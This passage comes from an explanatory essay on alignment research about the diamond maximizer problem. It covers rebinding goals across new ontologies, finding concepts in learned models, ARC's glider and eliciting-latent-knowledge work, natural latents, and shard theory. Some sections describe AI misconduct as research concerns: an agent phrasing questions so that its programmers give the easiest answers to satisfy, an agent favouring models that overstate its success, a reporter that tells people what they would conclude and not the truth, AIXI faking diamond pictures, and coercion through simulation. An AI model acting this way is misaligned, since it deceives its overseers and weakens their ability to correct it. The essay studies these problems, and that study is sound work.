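De Blanc called his method ad hoc and said that it was not tractable for large models. Diamond would need very large ones. Even a toy world of 100 sites, each with or without a carbon atom, has 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰, and a map between two models of that size has about 10⁶⁰ entries. But size and local optima are the least serious limits for the diamond problem, because it allows a computer of any size, and one that searched the possible maps finely enough would not get stuck on a poor answer.

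A worse problem is that someone has to supply both models, state by state. De Blanc imagined programmers describing a family of possible models in advance and writing the utility function for one of them. The method would then translate it to all the others before anyone switched the agent on. For a diamond maximizer, the family would have to include the true physics, and AIXI-atomic failed because of that same assumption.

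The method also matches whole states of the world, while the diamond count is made atom by atom. It would need to match objects with objects, so that the same correspondence worked in every crystal. It would also have to handle continuous space and time, and new sensors, which de Blanc left for others to work out.

Another problem would remain even with more elaborate models. Every column of φ has to add up to 1, so every new state gets matched to some mixture of old states and therefore gets some value. In ordinary chemistry the match should be good. Deep inside a star, where atoms have lost their electrons, nothing corresponds to a carbon atom with four bonds, but φ would still give those states a value. A maximizer looks for the state with the highest value, which may well be where the two models fit each other worst. *What's a good ontology?* (2015), an essay that discusses de Blanc's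 paper, reads it as a claim about small changes in ontology and notes that much work remains to determine which changes leave a model's answers intact.

Comparing only structure can fail to distinguish a state with diamond from one without. Suppose the old model includes a box that nothing can open or probe, with diamond inside in one state and glass in another. Swapping the two states in both maps leaves the total unchanged, so whether the agent values the box depends on where the hill-climbing started.

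An agent may need to rebind its goal even before it learns new physics. According to Arbital, a real agent would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered what protons are made of. It would also use several levels of description at once, modelling an aeroplane as wings for aerodynamics and as atoms for chemistry, and its goal would have to mean the same thing at every level. Arbital reported no known formal theory of probability for such multi-level models, even with unlimited computing power.

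### Is carbon-14 carbon?

Facts alone may not settle rebinding, which means identifying the old diamonds in the agent's new model. Carbon-14, for example, has six protons and eight neutrons in its nucleus, two more neutrons than ordinary carbon-12. It forms the same bonds but is heavier and radioactive. An agent that didn't know about neutrons had a single category for carbon, and now has to decide whether its goal covers both kinds.

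Yudkowsky's definition includes carbon-14 because it counts protons and ignores neutrons, but he knew about neutrons when he wrote it, and the agent's programmers did not. A rule that preserves chemical behaviour would include carbon-14, while one that preserves atomic weight, which chemists used in 1900 to list the elements, would exclude it. The agent could know everything about both kinds of carbon atom and still not know whether carbon-14 should count.

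Yudkowsky compared this with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person, in the sense of someone whose interests matter. People are used to valuing whole human minds, but then they learn that minds are made of parts and that chimpanzees have many of the same parts. A chimpanzee can reason about means and ends and can feel empathy, but it has a smaller frontal cortex and no recursive language, the ability to build phrases inside phrases without limit. Even if everyone agreed on these facts, redefining "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities would still mean deciding how much chimpanzees matter, and people draw on many moral considerations to decide that.

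The logic is the same in both cases, but the stakes are very different. About one in a trillion carbon atoms in the air is carbon-14, so an agent would fill the universe with much the same diamond whether or not it counted carbon-14. Its decision about what counts as a "person" could include or exclude whole populations. Choosing diamond as the goal therefore keeps this difficulty in the problem but makes it nearly harmless, which makes it easier to study the rest. Arbital suggests working on the formal part separately, by first finding a rule that would rebind the goal at least to carbon-12 and then finding a way to recognize the edge cases.

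Some changes in an agent's ontology may leave no good way to carry the goal over. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), the alignment researcher placed such changes on a continuum and said that for the extreme ones it may not be clear what to do. He also saw an agent's gains in capability as largely changes in its world model. If so, the most powerful agents have the greatest need for a rule for rebinding their goals.

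If rebinding depends on values, it is also unclear how an AI could learn to do it from facts. *Implications of automated ontology identification* considers a translator trained only on people's answers to factual questions. The paper asks where this translator would have got its information about what people want if it drew the boundaries of concepts where people would want them. One reader replied that the assumption that there was a single true boundary to find supplied this information.

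### Asking the programmers

The agent could describe the new situation to its programmers and ask what they meant, as people often do with each other. Arbital's *Inductive ambiguity* describes someone who has seen a few examples of a category, notices that several categories would fit them, and asks which one was intended, perhaps drawing new pictures to show the difference. A diamond maximizer could ask about carbon-14 in the same way.

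But the agent has to identify its programmers first, and it can't ask them for help until it has. If its goal describes them as creatures made of carbon atoms, and its new model contains only quantum fields, it has the same problem with "programmer" as with "diamond". Arbital suggests identifying them by their role, as the agents that caused the AI's code to exist. That description could survive a change in physics better than one based on what they are made of, but the agent would still have to recognize causes and other agents in its new model.

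The regress seems a smaller threat to this proposal than the risk that the agent will corrupt the answers. The agent needs only a rough idea of who its programmers are to reach people who can correct the rest, and it could ask while its old model still works well enough to find them. But once their answers determine its goal, it may gain by phrasing questions to get the replies that are easiest to satisfy. The programmers also have to understand the question. They could decide whether carbon-14 counts after a short lesson about neutrons, but they might not follow physics that took the agent a thousand years to discover.

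*Reward splintering for AI design* proposes a way to continue after that point. The AI would check with people at first and later extend its definitions without them, guided by people's general preferences for consistency, simplicity and caution. If several extensions seemed equally good, it would use a cautious mixture of them. Arbital prefers that the agent ask, especially when the different readings call for different strategies. Asking seems better as long as people can give an informed answer, because a mixture can commit the agent to goals that nobody intended.

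### Several problems with one name

The examples so far range from protons to chimpanzees, and it isn't obvious that one method should handle them all. In *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a master's thesis in philosophy at the University of Tartu, Rao Pärnpuu argued that researchers had been using one name for several problems, some much harder than others.

| What changes | Example | What might carry the goal over |
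|---|---|---|
| Level of detail, with a direct match | Heat turns out to be the motion of molecules | A bridge law, which equates a term in one theory with a term in the other |
| Level of detail, with many matches | Pain takes different physical forms in people and chimpanzees | More observation, and sometimes a theory |
| The whole theory | "Mass" means different things to Newton and Einstein | An understanding of both theories |
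| The surroundings | A program that knows only letters discovers punctuation | Attention to what the goal was for |
| Social meaning | A raised thumb is an insult in some cultures | Evidence from language and behaviour |

The first step of the diamond case belongs in the easiest row, because "a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons" is a bridge law. Pärnpuu also put the physical explanation of chemical bonds in that row, but expected the move to quantum physics to require a wider understanding of the theory. "Person" is listed under social meaning, so even a complete method for diamond might not help at all with it.

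Pärnpuu varied de Blanc's corridor to show how a change of surroundings differs from a change of detail. The agent still moves only left and right, but discovers that its corridor is one row of a four-by-four grid. It can carry on as before, since every row has a right end. But if the top row has a fifth square and the agent is in the second row, it can't reach the rightmost square in its world, and the original goal doesn't determine whether the end of its own row is good enough.

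For cases like this, Pärnpuu proposed that the agent simulate acting on the old model and on the new one, and keep whichever gives it more success. That looks risky, because an agent that chooses its model by how well it scores has a reason to prefer models that overstate its success. Pärnpuu also conceded that a goal carried over incorrectly might still produce plausible scores.

The thesis also reprints Armstrong's 2011 ranking of what could happen if an agent's goal did not survive. Armstrong rated the danger as low if the goal was so scrambled that the agent could no longer influence it. The most dangerous outcome was a goal with a lot of noise added, because the agent would still act competently and people would find the change hard to detect.

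### Valuing computations instead of physical states

The most developed later proposal, *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, 2021), avoids translating between physical ontologies. Kosoy and Appel considered giving every theory of physics its own map to the terms of the goal, as de Blanc did, but objected that such maps make strange hypotheses too simple. Once a hypothesis contains the translation, it takes only a few more bits to add a law such as "if all the paperclips are red, a constant of nature doubles". An agent that prefers simple hypotheses would then have to take such laws seriously.

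Their alternative is to attach value to computations. Hypotheses can describe the physical world in different terms, but each has consequences for which programs the universe runs. They extract those consequences with a mathematical operation they call the bridge transform. Roughly, the universe runs a program if the universe's physical state would have been different had the program's output been different. Suppose a lamp would be on with probability 0.8 if a program output 0, and with probability 0.3 if it output 1. The difference is 0.5, so the universe runs the program with a probability of at least 0.5.

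The programmers choose any theory of physics in which they can define diamond, such as the quantum mechanics of atoms and electrons. They write a program that simulates the theory and a function that counts the diamond in a simulated history. If the agent later decides that the world consists of something more fundamental, it keeps its goal and checks whether the more fundamental physics also carries out the program's computation for a history containing diamond. If there are several such histories, the one with the most diamond sets the score. Two definitions of diamond could agree in this universe and differ in others, and Kosoy and Appel regard the choice between them as a matter of definition.

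The method needs infra-Bayesianism, a theory of making decisions under deep uncertainty. As Kosoy explained in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), the agent uses a set of probability distributions instead of one, and chooses the action with the best result under the least favourable distribution in the set. Ordinary probability doesn't work here because an agent that already knows a program's output can't ask what would differ if the output were different, so the universe would count as running every program.

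This answers the question of rebinding, but it has its own difficulties. Kosoy and Appel did not know what to do if the chosen theory of physics involves chance. Their definition also seems to make a simulated diamond as good as a solid one, since a computer simulating a diamond-filled world would carry out the same computation. Simulating a crystal atom by atom would normally take far more matter than making one, so the agent might not do it. Still, people who want solid diamonds are unlikely to accept the two as equal.

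The objection that most troubled Kosoy was to a restriction called monotonicity, under which running more computations can never make things worse. It implies that even the worst world is at least as good as no world at all, which few people believe. The restriction matters little for a diamond maximizer, because more diamond is always better and an empty universe is its worst outcome. It does matter for human values, and a year later Kosoy still knew of no fix without some strange philosophical consequence. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) gives new definitions that remove the restriction.

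*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* questions the problem's assumption that a rational agent's preferences must be a function of complete physical configurations of the universe. If an agent can value "there is a diamond on the table" directly, it has no formula about atoms to rewrite when it learns new physics. It must still recognize diamonds on tables in its new model, so the difficulty moves from the goal to the agent's beliefs about when the statement is true.

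### Work with learned models

Recent experiments transfer knowledge between simple worlds that a program has explored for itself. *RoleWorld* (2026) describes objects by what they do. When the system moves to a new world, it keeps its rules about each role fixed, takes its old assignment of roles as a first guess, and refines that assignment as it interacts with the new world. This is close to de Blanc's principle that only structure matters, applied to objects instead of whole states. The system transfers a model, not a goal, and *RoleWorld* acknowledges that a finite record of experience may fit more than one division of the world into roles.

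*OPINE-World* (2026) comes closer to rebinding a goal. Its agent plays puzzle games without being told the rules and keeps its best guess at the aim as a sentence in ordinary English. On each new level, the sentence stays the same, but a language model turns it into a new list of yes-or-no tests on the objects present, and a planner searches for actions that pass them all. Utility rebinding was supposed to use a formula, but here it depends on the language model's judgement.

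De Blanc's requirement that models be built by hand may also be easier to relax than it once seemed. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an experimenter can recover an approximate table of how the world responds to actions from a sufficiently capable agent's choices. The experimenter offers the agent pairs of incompatible goals and records which one it pursues. The method gives no useful guarantee for agents that can handle only one-step goals. It could supply the tables Tˣ for an agent whose model nobody wrote, but the experimenter must already have a list of the world's states to express the goals. If the agent built its model from its own concepts, someone would first have to find out what those concepts are.

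## Can the diamond concept be found inside a world model?

An agent that learns its own model of the world will probably represent diamond somehow, because diamonds affect what it sees and what it can do. The diamond concept is whatever in the model represents diamond, and it is active when diamond is present or the agent is thinking about it. If programmers could find this concept, they could write a function that takes any modelled state of the world and returns the mass of diamond in it.

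With unlimited computing power, the rest of the agent would be easy to describe. The model predicts where each plan would lead, so a planner could evaluate every plan and carry out the one the function scores highest. AIXI-atomic worked much like this, except that its programmers fixed its physics in advance, while this agent learns its physics.

The crudest way to find the concept is to show the agent a few diamonds and see which parts of the model become active. But those parts might instead represent gems, glitter, or things that programmers hold up to a camera.

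*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* argues that being able to read an agent's world model would be enough for alignment, even if its plans and motives stayed opaque. Many parts of a mind have to look things up in the world model, so the model should store its concepts in a consistent format. Someone who worked out that format could read the whole model at once instead of decoding one concept at a time. The evidence that neural networks are organized this way is mixed. Researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It then described the tower as being in Rome, but did not mention the tower when it talked about Rome. If knowledge about diamonds is scattered like that, there may be no single diamond concept to find. The essay predicts that more capable systems will need a unified model, because they will have to plan across many subjects.

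### Models in a language people can read

AIXI's hypotheses can be any programs, so nobody could find diamonds in them. Arbital suggests allowing only models in a language that people know how to search. One candidate is the dynamic Bayesian network, a diagram of quantities at successive moments, with arrows showing which quantities influence which. These networks can represent any computer with limited memory, so the restriction excludes very little, but it lets someone look for the cause of a picture. A richer language would describe objects, the causal relations between them, and categories of similar objects nested inside broader ones. The simplest accurate description of the world in this language might already include a category for diamond, say number 803,844, and the programmers would then only have to find it in the list of categories.

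This could fail if the simplest description is a network that simulates some other program, with the diamonds hidden inside that program. Suppose that programmers write quantum chemistry software and use it as the fixed laws of the model. The learner can choose only a starting state and a rule for converting the simulated state into camera data. The programmers expect to find diamonds in the simulated chemistry. But the learner can put a computer in the starting state and have it run a better physics program, like the giant computer in AIXI-atomic's hypotheses. AIXI-atomic needed that computer because its physics was wrong, but this learner may build one just because doing so makes prediction more efficient. The search selects for accurate prediction, regardless of what people meant each part of the format to represent.

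Restrictions on a model work when its format can't express anything that violates them. For example, a convolutional neural network applies the same detectors all over an image, so it recognizes a pattern in much the same way wherever the pattern appears. Nobody has found a comparable restriction that would force a model to have a separate part for diamond.

### Letting compression find the concepts

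A different approach is to look for concepts that make the world shorter to describe. A simple example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that change at every step by a fixed rule. Some patterns never change, such as a ring of six live cells called a beehive. To compress a grid full of beehives, a program can store the pattern once and replace each copy with a pointer to it. Larger patterns can contain pointers to smaller ones, which gives a hierarchy of concepts. With enough computing power, the program could try every possible compressed description of this kind and keep the shortest one that reproduces the grid.

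That works only for exact copies, and no two oak trees or diamonds match atom for atom. One proposal for handling inexact copies gives each concept a prototype P and a number of instances I₁, I₂ and so on, and charges the concept

K(P) + Σᵢ [K(Iᵢ | P) + cᵢ].

K(P) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the prototype. K(Iᵢ | P) is the length of the shortest program that turns the prototype into instance i, and cᵢ covers details such as the instance's location. The best set of concepts gives the shortest total description of the world.

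Unfortunately, the shortest description treats the entire world as a single concept with a single instance. Its length is K(world) + K(world | world) + c, which is barely more than K(world), because the program that turns the world into itself is very short. Separate concepts take more bits because they repeat shared features. Suppose, with invented numbers, that storing all the oaks as one concept takes 1,600 bits and storing all the pines as another takes the same. Both descriptions use 300 bits for features that oaks and pines share, such as bark and branches. One program that draws both kinds of tree describes those features only once, so it takes about 2,900 bits instead of 3,200. Merging concepts never adds more than a few bits and often saves many, so it continues until one program generates everything, including diamonds.

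A later version of the proposal replaced the prototypes with functions that generate instances. Given no input, an oak-leaf function might return an average leaf, and longer inputs would produce odder leaves. Each function could call functions lower in the hierarchy, but it had to be simpler than a fixed limit, so no single function could contain a description of the whole world. The inputs had no limit, however, so one function could be an interpreter, a program that runs any program it receives as input, and the description of the world could go into that input. Limiting the inputs wouldn't work, because some individual parts of the world are too complicated to describe briefly. Even if the limit on functions was too low for an interpreter, several small functions might combine to make one.

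The scheme covered only worlds in which nothing moves, and the researcher who devised it concluded that it was probably time for a different approach. The researcher still expected almost any method that produced a model with separate parts to find the same physical concepts as people do, including diamond, but was much less sure about abstract concepts such as friendship.

*Research Agenda*, an alignment researcher's plan from September 2025, also relies on compression but is more optimistic. The aim is to build a complete world model with no agent attached. A program would compress a huge and varied body of data, with length measured in a language that people can read, such as Python. The program might have to invent concepts that no human has, but their definitions would count towards the total length. The hope is that the shortest definitions build up from Python in small, understandable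 steps. Defining a concept with a neural network would take a lot of length, because the definition would have to list all the network's parameters. Reading the finished model would be like learning a vast program and a new physics textbook together.

The plan assumes that the shortest description of the universe is also a tidy hierarchy of concepts, which seems to conflict with the collapse into one whole-world concept. The two may be compatible, because the shortest program for the whole world would probably save space by reusing subroutines, and one of those might correspond to diamond. But the scoring formula doesn't mark where one concept ends and the next begins, so the programmers would again be searching for diamond inside a program, though perhaps a much more readable one.

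Learning the concepts is also circular. A program can learn what diamonds have in common only from many examples of diamond. The diamond in a ring and the diamond on a drill bit consist of different atoms in different places, so the program must already be able to recognize diamonds to collect the examples. According to the plan, the theory of learning from examples already collected is well developed. Recognition is understood informally but has no mathematical theory yet, and hardly anyone has worked on how to collect the examples. The plan nevertheless gives an optimistic estimate of three to five years for the whole project.

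### What programs can do so far

Programs already learn readable models of very simple worlds. *OPINE-World*, which carries a goal from one level of a puzzle game to the next, also works out what objects are on each screen, lists them with their types and properties, and writes Python code that predicts how they will change. When a prediction is wrong, it revises the code, which has to reproduce everything seen so far.

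The system also keeps count of how each type of object has responded to each action. The games involve no randomness, so the same action on the same type of object in the same circumstances should always have the same effect. If the record is mixed, the model is missing a distinction, and the system looks for one that would explain the difference. This is a small-scale version of discovering that a category has hidden parts. The games come from the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, on which a language model scored 1.5% alone and 78.4% as part of the system. The full system completed 20 of the 25 games, compared with 12 when the counting was removed.

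Someone reading the code for one of these games could find the part that describes a particular kind of object and write a goal about it. But even here, concepts don't always correspond to separate parts of the code. When the researchers required the code to keep the rules for each type of object together, its predictions got worse, because many effects depend on several objects at once.

These games are much simpler than the physical world, because they take place on a grid, time moves in steps, and nothing happens at random. *One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can handle chance. From a single run through a survival game, it learned probabilistic rules, such as how a zombie tends to move towards the player. But it started with a list of the game's objects and their properties, so it didn't have to discover an ontology. To find diamond in the real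 world, a program would have to discover the objects, handle chance, and infer the existence of atoms too small for its camera to show.

### Searching by description

Even a readable model might contain thousands of unnamed categories. Arbital suggests searching for diamond by its structure. However the model represents protons, neutrons and electrons, the programmers could look for an object made of six of each that shares electrons with four similar objects arranged around it in a tetrahedron. A program could repeat the search whenever the model changed.

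The description can be too loose or too strict. "Things bound to four similar things" would also match silicon, whose crystals have the same structure as diamond. Requiring six neutrons would exclude carbon-13, which makes up about 1% of natural carbon. If the agent's model eventually stops using protons to describe matter, the search will find nothing and the problem of rebinding will return.

### Searching by cause

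People identified diamonds by what diamonds look like and what they can scratch long before they knew about atoms. Programmers might similarly define diamond as whatever causes a certain set of observations, but every observation has many causes. A picture of a diamond depends on the lamp, the camera and the volcano that carried the stone to the surface, as well as on the stone itself.

*Finding gliders in the game of life*, from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), works through a small example of how to pick out the right cause. The example uses a glider, a pattern of five live cells that reappears one square to the right and one square down after four steps in empty space. In the example, imaginary scientists know nothing about gliders or the rules of the game. They have only two sensors, A and B, on a diagonal 25 cells apart, and each sensor reports whether its cell is alive.

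Sensors A and B each fire on 0.1% of timesteps. If they were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of timesteps. The scientists see this on 0.01% of timesteps, a hundred times as often. They guess that something travels from A to B, and they train a model to predict the sensor data. Suppose the model makes its predictions by filling a large grid at random, with 10% of the cells alive, and running the Game of Life for 1,000 steps. Gliders appear somewhere in that calculation, but nothing labels them.

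ARC proposes searching for the reason the model produces so many paired firings. An argument that treats every cell as independent predicts one pair in a million steps, so it doesn't contain the reason. A better argument is that gliders cause the pairs. About 0.004% of positions in the random grid contain the five cells of a glider, the cells in the glider's path are likely to be empty, and a glider travelling along the diagonal from A to B reaches B 100 steps after A. This argument predicts about 40 pairs in a million steps. It includes the mechanism, but its prediction is less than half the true number, partly because it leaves out gliders that form later.

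The argument also provides a way to detect gliders. When the sensors produce a new pair of firings, a program checks whether the events in the argument took place, that is, whether the five cells appeared and the path was clear. Nobody has to look inside the model and recognize a glider, which no one could do by eye in a system with trillions of parameters.

Other mechanisms might produce a few of the pairs. Suppose gliders account for 99.99% of the correlation and another pattern, the acorn, accounts for the rest. If the scientists require an explanation to cover at least 99.9% of the correlation, one that leaves out acorns is acceptable. When an acorn causes a new pair, the program can therefore find an acceptable explanation that doesn't apply to that pair, and it flags the pair as possibly not due to a glider.

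The same strictness rejects some real gliders. A glider gun is a pattern that produces one glider after another. Its gliders cause paired firings in the ordinary way, but they did not form by chance in the random grid, as the argument requires. To fix this, ARC suggests looking for the latest common cause of the two firings. The starting grid is one common cause, but the glider just before it reaches A is a later one. To find it, the program would consider only explanations that account for both the correlation in the training data and each of the two new firings. If all of these also explain why the new firings came as a pair, the program would attribute the pair to a glider.

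ARC was not sure this would work. A correlation is a fact about many cases, and it is unclear what it means to explain one in a single case. ARC thought one mathematical scheme could give the idea a meaning but did not know how far it would generalize. The method might also flag every new case as suspect. Almost any new case has some feature that was rare in training, and an explanation that assumes the feature is absent would cover nearly all the training data but not the new case. ARC hoped to exclude explanations that bring in irrelevant features but had not settled how.

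### Does it matter where a diamond came from?

ARC also applied the method to strawberries, by looking for the usual reason why a certain shape, colour, flavour and seed pattern occur together. The results would often be wrong, which is instructive for diamond.

| Strawberry case | Would ARC's method accept it? | Similar case for diamond | Is it diamond by Yudkowsky's definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
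| A fruit that a robot picks in a field | Yes | A stone that a robot mines | Yes |
| A laboratory imitation with the same look and taste | No | Cubic zirconia | No |
| A fruit from a plant grown with a copied genome | No | A crystal grown in a laboratory | Yes |
| An atom-for-atom replica | No | A crystal assembled atom by atom | Yes |

ARC decided that rejecting the replica was correct. The replica's properties occur together because a machine copied them, not because strawberries evolved that way. ARC compared this with asking an AI to take you somewhere. You would not want it to kill you and create a perfect copy at the destination.

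A diamond maximizer would need to count the replica as diamond. It would probably make its crystals by methods that nobody has tried, so a detector trained on mined stones might reject nearly everything it made, even though a crystal's history doesn't affect whether it counts as diamond. Identifying the latest common cause would solve this problem if the idea could be made precise. A diamond's hardness, sparkle and X-ray scattering pattern all depend on the arrangement of its atoms. That arrangement comes later in the chain of causes than the volcano or the factory, so a method that identified it would accept diamonds of any origin.

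### Who is causing the pictures?

Yudkowsky's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* describes a stranger weakness of goals that depend on the causes of observations. A distant superintelligence could simulate many copies of the agent, each receiving the same data as the original. The agent couldn't tell whether it was the original or a copy. If it believed there were 999 copies and treated all 1,000 possibilities as equally likely, it would be 99.9% sure that it was in a simulation.

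The most probable cause of the AI's diamond pictures is then the superintelligence's computer. The superintelligence can decide what counts as a diamond in the simulation and which actions produce more diamonds, so it could arrange for the copies to get the most diamond by doing whatever it wants done in the real world. The original AI, expecting to be a copy, would do the same. Another version of the entry, *probable environment hacking*, credits Christiano with noticing the problem and Rolf Nelson with an earlier, less general suggestion.

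The superintelligence doesn't need to send the agent anything, but the attack works only if the agent reasons about distant minds and what they are likely to simulate. The objection is therefore weak against a system with limited knowledge and a narrow job, but stronger against a full diamond maximizer, which has a vast computer and a reason to think about the whole universe. The unreflective version of the problem seems to avoid the threat by assuming that there are no similar agents.

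### The diamond in the vault

ARC developed the glider example as part of its work on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI to report what it knows even when people can't check. In the standard illustration of this problem, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and can predict what the security camera will show after any plan. A thief might steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI's model would include the theft, but the predicted video would look fine. Researchers want to train a reporter, an extra component that uses the knowledge in the model to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" But training might instead produce a reporter that gives the answer a person watching the video would give.

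This tests whether an AI reports honestly, and it doesn't give the AI a goal about diamonds. The reporter only has to give a yes-or-no answer about one stone, and it can call a case ambiguous, such as a plan that takes the diamond apart and reassembles it molecule by molecule. People can then choose a plan that gets a clear yes. A maximizer, however, needs a diamond count for every outcome it compares, including strange ones. A good reporter would still be useful, because finding out whether the model represents a diamond in the vault is part of finding the diamond concept.

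Diamond is also easier to ask about than most things. Suppose an AI surgeon turned a dog into its mirror image. Every organ would look healthy, but the dog would starve because its body could not use ordinary food. If a reporter were asked whether the dog was healthy, its answer could be misleading unless it took into account what people want for their dogs. A mirror-image diamond is still a diamond, and nobody would mind the change.

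### The natural abstraction hypothesis

All these searches would be easier if the model already treated diamond as a distinct kind of thing. The natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect that it will. It holds that different learners facing the same world come to use many of the same concepts, because the concepts reflect how the world is organized. The way children learn words is some evidence for this. A small child can learn a word from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if the child had to consider every way of grouping objects. The child must therefore have mostly formed the concept before hearing the word.

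Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved when one learner can be sure that its concept will translate into another's. They imagine two learners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between the parts with a latent variable, a quantity that appears in the model but that nobody observes directly. Alice's latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

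Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0

Mediation means that once Alice knows Λ, she can learn nothing more about one part from the other. H is the uncertainty that remains, in bits, so redundancy means that either part alone is enough to work out Λ. Temperature comes close to meeting both conditions for two separated regions of a gas in a sealed container. Measuring either region gives the temperature of both, and once the temperature is known, the motions of the molecules in one region give almost no information about those in the other.

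If Alice's variable is natural, she can calculate it from any variable Bob might use that also satisfies mediation, because Bob's variable must contain all the information that the two parts share and Alice's contains only shared information. Wentworth and Lorell also proved that no other kind of variable has this guarantee. Bob could use a complete description of X₁ as his variable, or a complete description of X₂. Alice's variable must therefore be calculable from each of these, which is the redundancy condition, if she is to calculate it from any variable he might choose.

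The guarantee weakens gradually when the conditions hold only approximately. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, records whether most flips were heads, and then repeats the process. The two results nearly always agree unless the coin is very close to fair. The theorem then implies that someone who knew the bias would have, on average, at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority result, compared with one bit for a single flip of a fair coin.

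Diamond should do well by this standard. An observer can tell that a crystal is diamond by examining either of two separate pieces of it, so this information is redundant. If Bob's variable explains everything the two pieces have in common, it must therefore contain the information that the crystal is diamond. This holds even though being diamond is not a complete natural latent. The pieces also share other properties, such as their temperature and the crystal's orientation, so being diamond does not satisfy mediation by itself.

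The result is also relevant to utility rebinding. If a concept from an old theory is natural over things the theory predicted correctly, a new theory that explains the same connections must contain enough information to recover it. De Blanc's method searched for the best map between two models but gave no reason to expect a good one to exist.

But the theorem does not provide a way to find the translation. If Bob's variable lists every atom in one piece of the crystal, it determines whether the crystal is diamond, but no part of his model represents diamond separately. The learners must also agree on how to divide the world into parts, and some parts have no natural latent between them. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that efficient learners will often represent natural latents separately, because these are the smallest summaries that still explain the connection between the parts,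 but experiments are needed to show whether real systems do this.

### Do neural networks converge?

A neural network represents each input as a long list of numbers, which gives the input a position in an abstract space. Researchers can compare two networks by finding the same input's nearest neighbours in each space and counting how many match. If four of the ten nearest neighbours of a diamond picture are the same in both networks, the overlap is 40%. The Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is that networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow more capable, because they are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. It resembles the natural abstraction hypothesis but is about whole representations rather than particular concepts.

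Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, tested the idea on networks that learn to predict how simulated scenes will change. The networks received their images through different vision systems, which stayed fixed during training. Most of the networks came to represent the scenes more similarly as they learned to predict, but one that used ResNet, an older kind of vision system, did not. Among the others, longer training did not steadily increase the similarity.

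Li and colleagues then joined the first three layers of one network to the last three of another, using small trained adapters. In a maze task, one hybrid succeeded 90% of the time, while both original networks succeeded every time. In a harder task involving a wall, the same hybrid succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 90% and 86% for the originals. Some other combinations failed almost completely. So the networks share some usable structure, though the adapters may account for some of the hybrids' success.

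Other studies question the measurements. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that larger networks can score as more similar just because of their size and number of layers. As *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) summarizes the result, correcting for chance similarity largely removes the trend towards convergence in measures that compare the spaces as a whole. The trend survives in measures of which inputs are neighbours, but the networks don't agree on how far apart the neighbours are. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) disputes part of this, arguing that the correction itself can remove the trend when researchers apply it to the best match among many layers. Whether the spaces as a whole converge therefore remains an open question.

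*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random, untrained parameters had a similarity of 0.864 on one measure that compares whole representation spaces, while trained ones had only 0.612. Much of the resemblance between models must therefore come from their shared design rather than from training. The similarity that remained after training was mostly in how the models processed their inputs, before they reached a decision. This is strong evidence against treating a high similarity score as proof of shared concepts. It doesn't show that the concepts differ, since two models could represent diamond in the same way while differing in much else.

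The evidence closest to diamond comes from chemistry. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some read chemical formulas as text and others received the positions of atoms in space, yet their representations of small molecules were more alike than any previously found between language and vision models. Among models of materials, those that predicted energies more accurately were also more similar to the best one. The paper's main measure of similarity was based on neighbours, which is the kind of measure for which the trend survives correction.

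That agreement held for matter similar to what was in the models' training data. When Edamadaka and colleagues gave models trained mainly on materials a set of very different molecules, nearly all the models produced representations that contained little information. By some measures the representations became more alike, but only because they had lost the same details. An ordinary diamond is familiar enough that good models would probably agree about it. A maximizer also has to evaluate arrangements of matter that nobody has ever made, and for those, agreement between models may only mean that they are missing the same details.

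## How might training produce an agent that wants diamonds?

Earlier approaches require someone to write a formula about diamond or find the diamond concept inside the agent's model. A newer approach uses training to avoid both. Developers train a neural network by adjusting its parameters, the many numbers that determine its behaviour, until it does well at some task. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is even roughly right, a large network that has learned to predict pictures and text will already have a diamond concept. Rewarding the network might then tie its decisions to that concept.

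Alex Turner (2022), in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, worked out a detailed version of this idea. It is a training story, a step-by-step account of how a training process would produce a model with the intended goal, and why. The format comes from the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. Turner invented many of the details and expected a lot of them to be wrong. He wanted to see whether any step looked impossible.

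Turner wanted an agent that makes a great many diamonds, not a pure maximizer. Turner stressed this in a note added in December 2022, calling it extremely hard and "anti-natural" to get an agent that, after reflection, optimizes one simple quantity. So even if the whole story worked, it would not solve Yudkowsky's problem as stated, but it would show how an agent's goal can be about a physical thing.

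### What reward does, according to shard theory

Turner's story depends on shard theory, an account of how minds acquire values that Pope, Turner and colleagues developed in a series of essays, *Shard Theory* (2022). A shard is an influence on an agent's decisions that past reward has strengthened and that is active in certain situations. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner then worked, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The person's brain registers a reward and strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to meet the friend or to tell a joke. After many such moments, the person has a friendship shard, which affects decisions that involve friends.

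In this theory, reward changes the agent, but the agent doesn't have to want reward. AIXI plans to get as much reward as possible, so it has a reason to fake pictures of diamonds. A trained network might instead come to want whatever it was thinking about when the reward arrived. Turner expects such agents to care about reward too, but only weakly, because they would start thinking about it after they had come to care about other things.

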